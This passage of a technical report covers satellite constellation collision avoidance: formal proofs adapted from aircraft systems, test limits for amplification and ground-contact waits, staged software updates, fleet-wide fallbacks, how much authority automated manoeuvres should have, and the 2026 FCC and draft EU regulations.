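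Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore worked out separately where each piece of advice is safe, assuming the weakest response that still counts as obeying it. Suppose two aircraft approach each other in level flight at the same height, and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m per second). The pilot may take five seconds to react and then accelerate upwards at only a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches the required speed 3.1 seconds later, having climbed about 12 m, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the full 100 feet. The advice is safe only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the other aircraft gets within 500 feet horizontally.

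A computer-assisted proof shows that no dangerous approach can occur if the encounter starts in a safe region and each new piece of advice is safe when the system gives it. Comparing these regions with the system's table revealed cases in which its actual advice conflicted with the theorem. Finding those cases may have been as valuable as the proof.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort in this work at hundreds of hours and automates the step that turns a trajectory into an explicit safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how engineers can reuse the proof when they describe the safe region differently.

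The theorem by Jeannin and colleagues assumes that there are two aircraft, that the other one flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot obeys the system's advice in time. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, ACAS X's predecessor and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, so pilots might not have obeyed even a correct system.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can also manoeuvre. It proves that, under stated conditions, the protected aircraft always has a move that prevents a collision. One condition limits the other aircraft's vertical acceleration, so that the protected aircraft can overcome even its worst manoeuvre. The two satellites in the crossing example don't meet a condition of this kind, because each can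 cancel whatever delay the other chooses.

Neither proof covers a third aircraft. ACAS X has a special instruction to level off when several aircraft pose a threat, but Jeannin and colleagues left it out because their model could not represent it. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) describes follow-on conflicts among aircraft too. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) points out that earlier research had mostly considered two aircraft with only one of them equipped. Encounters with several threats are rare in the air because controllers separate most traffic beforehand. They would be more common in a crowded orbital shell, so a satellite version of the ACAS X proof would cover less of the risk.

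Proof and simulation work best on different parts of the problem. Engineers can prove that the rule for which spacecraft moves never assigns incompatible duties, and use simulation to find out how often data arrive too late for the rule to work.

### A test plan for a shell of 1,000 satellites

Suppose an operator plans a shell of 1,000 satellites at 550 km and expects each to make 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid outside objects. As before, each satellite has a budget of 350 manoeuvres for five years and keeps 70 in reserve. The figures are illustrative, but the method of deriving limits from them applies to any fleet.

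| Stage | Amount | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Planned fleet in planned traffic | 3,000 fleet-years | No collision, and all limits on amplification and waiting hold |
| 60 combinations of fleet size, density and software versions | 50 fleet-years each | Limits on amplification and waiting hold |
| Shared faults | Each fault at several times and in several traffic situations | At most 100 satellites lose control before the operator stops the fault |
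| Search for the worst case | A computing budget fixed in advance | Engineers explain and repair every failure found |
| Shadow mode, once the shell is full | One month | No decision breaks a limit |

The 60 combinations add another 3,000 fleet-years, or 50 years for each combination. Fifty years without a collision show only that a combination's collision rate is below about 6% a year, which is not enough to establish a rate of one in 1,000. Fifty years are enough for cascades and waiting times, which produce thousands of observations in a single year. The month in shadow mode yields about 4,000 decisions, so if none of them breaks a limit, the rate of such decisions is below about one in 1,400.

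**The amplification factor must be at most 0.25.** Without the reserve, each satellite can make 280 manoeuvres in five years, or 56 a year. If *A* is the average amplification factor, 40 × (1 + *A*) must not exceed 56, so *A* can be at most 0.4. A limit of 0.25 leaves room for outside traffic to grow by 12%.

At this limit, each manoeuvre causes 0.2 others on average. If each causes either one or none, the expected number of chains with 15 or more follow-on manoeuvres in 3,000 fleet-years is 0.004. The constellation should therefore fail the test if even one chain that long occurs, even if the average is within the limit, because such a chain suggests that disturbances grow in some part of the shell.

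**No satellite should wait more than four hours for a ground contact.** The satellites finalize their burns five hours ahead, and other operators need an hour to respond, so each new plan has to reach the ground within four hours. If the ground stations serve 600 satellites per 90-minute orbit in strict rotation, each satellite gets a contact at least every two orbits, or three hours. The engineers then remove stations from the simulation until a satellite waits longer than four hours. In theory, this happens when the stations can serve fewer than 500 satellites per orbit, since the rotation then takes three orbits, or four and a half hours. If it happens with fewer stations removed, some satellites are missing their turn in the rotation.

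**Simultaneous loss of control: at most 100 satellites.** This limit comes from the collision risk while the operator restores control. Let *k* be the number of disabled satellites and *D* the number of objects in the shell that could never dodge. The gas-particle formula used for the CRASH Clock gives the expected number of possible collisions in a time *T* as

(*k*²/2 + *kD*) × *A* × *v* × *T* / *V*,

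where *A* is now the collision area. The table assumes that *D* is 150 and that recovery takes three days. The area (300 m²), the relative speed (10 km per second) and the thickness of the shell (30 km) are the same as in the earlier calculation for Starlink.

| Satellites disabled | Chance of a possible collision within three days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 300 | 1 in 260 |
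| 1,000 | 1 in 36 |

A limit of 100 failed satellites keeps the risk of each incident below one in 1,000 and determines how quickly the operator has to respond. If a software fault disables 20 satellites an hour and the operator recognises a shared cause after the tenth failure, there are four and a half hours left to stop the fault. A fault that strikes on a fixed date leaves no time to respond, so the fleet passes only if no more than 100 satellites contain it.

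## Operating rules that limit a collective failure

Traffic, software and other operators' behaviour change after launch, so a constellation that passed its tests can later exceed the limits it was tested against. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the quantities measured in the tests, and decide beforehand what to do when one of them changes.

### What to watch in service

The table continues the example of the 1,000-satellite shell, where outside objects cause 40,000 manoeuvres a year and follow-on manoeuvres may add at most 10,000. The levels are illustrative.

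| Quantity | Level that calls for action | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on manoeuvres per manoeuvre against an outside object | Weekly average above 0.25, or one chain of 15 | Suspend slot changes and find where the chains begin |
| Avoidance burns planned but not yet made, in a group of 50 neighbouring satellites | 10 | Check the plans jointly and postpone routine burns |
| Manoeuvres a satellite has left above its reserve | 50, or about one year's supply | Prepare a replacement and plan the descent |
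| Battery charge | Less than one pass through the Earth's shadow and one burn require | Stop serving users from that satellite |
| Age of another object's predicted position | Eight hours, or five in a severe storm | Request new observations and assume a larger uncertainty |
| Missed risk targets per 10,000 manoeuvres, by software version | Clearly higher for the new version | Pause the update |

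Some of these figures need time to become reliable. The shell has about 110 outside triggers a day, so near the limit chance makes the daily amplification factor vary by about 0.05 and the weekly average by 0.02. A rise from 0.15 to 0.25 could be due to chance on one day, but not over a week.

The count of pending burns gives a faster warning. With five hours' notice, about 29 avoidance burns are pending across the shell, an average of one to two per group. Ten would be pending in one group by chance only about once a year, so an alarm at that level more often means a chain of manoeuvres, a bad forecast or a new cloud of fragments.

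The operator has to check propellant and power on the worst-placed satellites, because these can run short while the average is still adequate. At 550 km, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each orbit in shadow. Flying edge-on to reduce drag may also reduce the sunlight it collects, so a storm that makes many satellites fly this way could drain their batteries at the same time.

The age limits come from the storm of May 2024. NASA's Aura satellite sank at a steady rate that was faster than predicted, so its position error grew with the square of time, at about 2.3 km × *t*² with *t* in days. A prediction was off by about 100 m after five hours and 250 m after eight. If one of the eight-hourly updates had been missed, the error would have reached 1 km before the next one arrived.

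### Updating the software in stages

Sending an update first to 1% of a fleet of 10,000 limits a new fault to 100 satellites. This slows testing, because a small group makes few manoeuvres, assumed in the table to be 46 per satellite per year. It takes 300 manoeuvres without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and about 28,000 to match Starlink's record.

| Share updated | Satellites exposed | Time for 300 manoeuvres | Time for 28,000 manoeuvres |
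|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 24 days | 6 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.4 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 5,000 | 11 hours | 6 weeks |

A 1% stage can therefore catch a gross fault but cannot show that the new version is as reliable as the old one. It also misses rare triggers. The Starlink fleet missed its risk target five times in half a year because of the retired probe RBSP A. At that rate, 1% of the fleet would encounter such a case about once in ten years. Engineers can partly compensate for this by replaying every recorded hard case in simulation before the first stage.

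Slow stages prolong the period in which old and new versions interact, and they delay repairs. If an update corrects a dangerous fault, holding it at 1% of a 10,000-satellite constellation for a month leaves the other 9,900 satellites with the fault during that time. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how dangerous the old version is. SpaceX mentions software updates in its July 2026 report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but doesn't say how it stages them.

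It also matters which satellites are updated first. If the first hundred are scattered, they rarely come near each other. Updating two orbital planes that cross would test the new version against itself much sooner, but a fault would leave a larger gap in coverage.

Each satellite also needs a way to return to the old version. It can keep that version on board and switch back if the new one breaks a limit or if the satellite loses contact with the ground for too long. When thousands of satellites switch back at once, that is also a fleet-wide change, so engineers have to test it too.

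### Running different software in parts of the fleet

Staging updates leaves satellites running different software for weeks, and an operator could make that difference permanent. Two different programs would still share some failures, as the experiment by Knight and Leveson showed, and even if they shared none, the gain would be limited.

Suppose each program has a fault every ten years that disables all satellites running it. If two programs each run half the fleet, faults come twice as often and disable half as many satellites each time. Each fault then causes only a quarter as many collisions between disabled satellites, so their long-run total halves. Collisions between disabled satellites and debris stay just as frequent, because there are twice as many faults and each causes half as many of these collisions.

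The main benefit of splitting the fleet between two programs is a smaller worst case. If one program fails, half the fleet keeps working and can dodge the rest. But the operator has to develop and test both programs, and half of all encounters within the fleet are permanently between spacecraft running different ones. Both programs must therefore use the same rule for who passes first, so they are not fully independent.

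### Limiting how many satellites burn at once

In the May 2024 storm, so many Starlink satellites climbed at once that their published paths all became useless at the same time. An operator with 1,000 satellites could let at most 100 make a routine burn in any one orbit. If 400 needed to climb, the last group would wait almost five hours. A satellite sinking as fast as the Starlink satellite at 566 km did in that storm would lose about 140 m of altitude during the wait. That seems a small loss in exchange for keeping the other satellites' paths predictable in the meantime.

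The limit should not apply to avoidance burns. A satellite that waits three hours for permission, and so burns nine hours before the close approach instead of twelve, needs a burn a third larger. If many avoidance burns are due together, they should be checked jointly. The queue for routine burns should rotate, or the same satellites will always climb last.

### Separating the fleets

A limit of this kind works only inside one fleet. Hugh Lewis favours giving each fleet separate orbits, which gives an advantage to the fleets that arrive first because altitudes are scarce.

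If each fleet needs a band 30 km thick and a gap of 5 km, only seven fleets fit between 350 and 600 km. Lewis's study of critical sizes covered 16 constellations, though some fly higher. Operators are not moving towards separate bands either. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Lewis expects China's Thousand Sails constellation to occupy regions similar to Starlink's, and several proposed orbital data centres are likely to use the same convenient orbits.

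A regulator could reduce the first arrival's advantage by reassigning bands when licences end. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order that replaces the US licensing rules, makes that harder by lengthening the usual term for a constellation from 15 to 20 years and letting the operator replace satellites up to the authorised number. The licence does not reserve an altitude, but a newcomer that wants an unoccupied one may have to wait longer.

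Low orbits also offer protection, because drag removes failed satellites. STARLINK-32445 lost the ability to manoeuvre in June 2026 at about 462 km, and SpaceX expects it to re-enter within ten months. Another satellite that failed that month re-entered 22 days later. However, satellites in low orbits need more propellant to hold altitude and are more exposed to storms, one of which caused the loss of 38 new satellites in February 2022.

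### Why switching avoidance off is not a safe state

Many machines have a state in which they can wait for help. A train can stop, and InnoCube could tumble without harm. But a satellite in a crowded shell keeps moving at nearly 8 km per second even when its software fails.

The effect of switching off avoidance on all 1,000 satellites in the example depends on whether they still hold their slots. If they do, the layout keeps them apart, and the danger comes from the 150 objects in the shell that cannot dodge. If they stop all manoeuvring, they also endanger each other. The gas-particle formula gives the following results.

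| What stops | Chance of a possible collision within three days | Average time until one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance only | 1 in 155 | 15 months |
| All manoeuvring | 1 in 36 | 3.5 months |

Both results assume that other fleets' satellites dodge every time. Some would not, because their operators leave the dodging to the fleet that has just stopped, as NASA does with SpaceX.

Switching off avoidance on one satellite for one encounter can be sensible, as it may have been when a OneWeb satellite steered past a Starlink satellite in 2021. A fallback for a whole fleet has to keep some avoidance running. It could work as follows:

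1. Each satellite cancels slot changes and other optional burns, and keeps to its last published path.
2. A small separate program takes over avoidance. It knows only a few burns and a fixed ranking that decides which of two satellites moves.
3. The operator tells other operators about the change, so that those who can move take over conjunctions that the fallback cannot resolve.
4. A satellite that cannot burn turns edge-on to approaching objects, as STARLINK-2140 did.

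The separate program will waste propellant because it cannot search for the best burn. It can also only protect satellites temporarily, because the conjunction messages it depends on become outdated during an outage. Engineers have to test it with the entire fleet running it at once, since a rule that works for one failed satellite may move a thousand satellites in the same direction.

### How much authority to leave the machine

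The fallback raises the question of what software may do when its information is poor. Oktenli proposed an answer in September 2026, which is to keep three layers of collision avoidance separate:

- The evidence layer estimates where objects may be and how uncertain that estimate is.
- The decision layer compares possible actions, their costs and the risk that remains.
- The authority layer determines which kinds of manoeuvre the software may start, under what conditions, and who can veto them or change that permission.

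An automated chain that starts a burn whenever the probability of collision (Pc) passes a threshold merges all three. Whoever sets the threshold also grants permission for the burn, perhaps without realising it. Oktenli would let software make small, reversible corrections within pre-approved limits. Larger moves, burns near protected regions and cases of unclear intent would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval. Warnings would include the age of the data, the version of the model and the source of the covariance, so that the authority layer could consider them.

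The central principle is "authority contraction", under which the software's authority narrows when data become outdated, models give conflicting results, coordination fails or nobody knows whether the other object can manoeuvre. Its authority should not widen just because time is running out. The principle is needed because software working from a wrong position may order a burn that causes a collision.

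STARLINK-32710 is a hard case for this principle. Nobody at Starlink could know whether the other satellite would burn again, so the software's authority should have narrowed. But by the time the Starlink satellite had a plan, only about two and a half hours remained. Shifting its position by 1 km then required a velocity change of about 3.7 cm per second. Waiting an hour for approval would have raised that to 6.2 cm per second, and waiting two hours would have left it with no time to fire its engine, as happened with STARLINK-2140.

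Oktenli foresees part of this problem. He writes that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous, and he allows software with poor data to carry out the safest response already authorised for that situation. The principle therefore still works here, but only if the operator has authorised a suitable burn in advance and has not made doing nothing the standard response.

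Limiting the size and kind of burn is a better way to narrow the software's authority than raising the Pc threshold. Poor data already lower the calculated Pc, so with a higher threshold the software might ignore even a predicted direct hit. Software with poor data might instead be allowed to change the satellite's speed by up to 5 cm per second, provided that the new path stays clear of every other known object and leads back to the slot. Under that rule, STARLINK-32710 could have dodged at once, but not an hour later.

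A storm worsens the data for all satellites at once. If a tenth of Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres then needed human approval, at half an hour each, the work would occupy more than two analysts around the clock. If all of them did, it would occupy 24. Human approval is therefore a shared resource that can run out, so an operator should use it for isolated cases and switch to a fallback approved in advance when many satellites lose authority at once.

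### What regulators ask for

Much of the public evidence about Starlink comes from reports that SpaceX files with the FCC every six months. SpaceX first committed to these reports voluntarily, and the FCC then wrote the commitments into its orders of April 2021 and December 2022. The reports cover conjunctions and manoeuvres, retired and failed satellites, re-entries, and every case in which a satellite missed its risk target.

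SpaceX complained in its July 2026 report that few other operators have to publish such figures, so nobody can tell how its results compare. It argued that this could mislead the public and was already distorting policy discussions. It wanted every operator to have the same duty, including companies licensed abroad that want to serve American customers.

#### The new US rules

Three weeks later, on 22 July 2026, the FCC adopted its new licensing rules, Part 100. They require operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit to file safety reports every six months, which meets much of SpaceX's complaint. Operators with an FCC licence or access to the US market must also share their ephemerides and name a contact for collision avoidance, but the rules do not cover operators with neither.

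The reports will cover conjunctions, satellites removed from service and re-entries. NASA had suggested adding high-risk events and the quality of ephemerides. The FCC declined to require more detail for now, but is asking for comments on some of these additions. Its description of the reports does not mention missed risk targets, which in SpaceX's case are the best public evidence of shared causes.

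For low Earth orbit, the FCC at first only encourages operators to update ephemerides every eight hours. It also encourages them to announce when a satellite cannot manoeuvre or its collision-avoidance system is down. A fleet-wide fallback would depend on these announcements.

Another rule requires an operator that receives a conjunction warning to take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk. Previously, applicants had to certify that they would do so. The duty applies to each operator separately and does not determine which spacecraft should move, so two operators could both comply by moving their spacecraft and still cause a collision.

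The FCC will generally receive less information from applicants before launch. Applicants mostly certify that they comply instead of describing how, and they can receive a conditional licence before they file a plan for limiting debris, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*. The FCC has since also voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Faster licensing need not make constellations less safe, but it gives a regulator fewer chances to ask how a fleet behaves as a whole.

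#### The draft EU Space Act

The European Union is negotiating a law that comes closer to addressing cascades. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a draft dated 30 March, sets three principles for an avoidance manoeuvre after a high-risk alert between two manoeuvrable spacecraft. The manoeuvre must give the greatest weight to protecting crewed vehicles, reduce the risk to at most a tenth of the threshold for manoeuvring, and "not create unreasonable risks of secondary conjunctions".

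The last principle applies to each burn separately, so a long chain of burns could use up the fleet's propellant even if each one complied by creating only a modest risk of another. The second principle similarly doesn't limit the total risk from many manoeuvres. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, a manoeuvre that left a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 would comply, but a fleet that made 10,000 such manoeuvres a year could have an annual collision risk of almost 10%.

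The EU draft does more than the US rules to settle which spacecraft moves to avoid a collision. The two operators would first try to agree, and if they failed, the EU's collision-avoidance service would recommend a plan. *Sustainability in Orbit*, an analysis by the law firm E+H, compares this to right-of-way rules at sea and in the air, but warns that the process depends on improvised contact when one operator is not registered with the service. Operators would also have to justify their choice of orbit before launch and provide daily forecasts that include planned manoeuvres. Constellations of 10 or more satellites would have extra duties, including propellant planning, and those of 100 or more would have stricter ones.

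None of this is law yet. In May, member states still disagreed about the law's scope and about satellites with both civil and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act* reports that the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement in the second half of the year. But the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version only on 19 November, by 72 votes to one, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. An agreement before the end of 2026 therefore looks unlikely.

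#### Asking for evidence about the whole fleet

Neither the reporting duties in the US order nor the traffic rules in the European draft require operators to report how many manoeuvres set off others, or how many satellites one fault could disable, and no other authority appears to require this. The FCC could obtain some of this evidence by adding two figures to the new reports: the number of conjunctions that an operator's own earlier burns created, and the largest number of satellites that lost collision avoidance at the same time.

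Those figures would be available only after launch. Tommaso Sgobba wants regulators to require a forecast of avoidance manoeuvres before they grant a licence. An applicant would have to state how many manoeuvres its constellation will need each year, given the constellation's size and density, and whether the satellites have enough fuel and automation to perform them. He regards crowding as a predictable engineering workload that regulators can plan for.

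Such a forecast would have to include follow-on manoeuvres. In the example shell, an amplification factor above 0.4 would make satellites reach their reserve early, even if the forecast of outside encounters were right. The applicant cannot know how many satellites others will launch or which thresholds they will choose, so the forecast should cover several levels of traffic. The regulator could then compare the forecast with the six-monthly reports and require a new analysis before allowing the fleet to grow.
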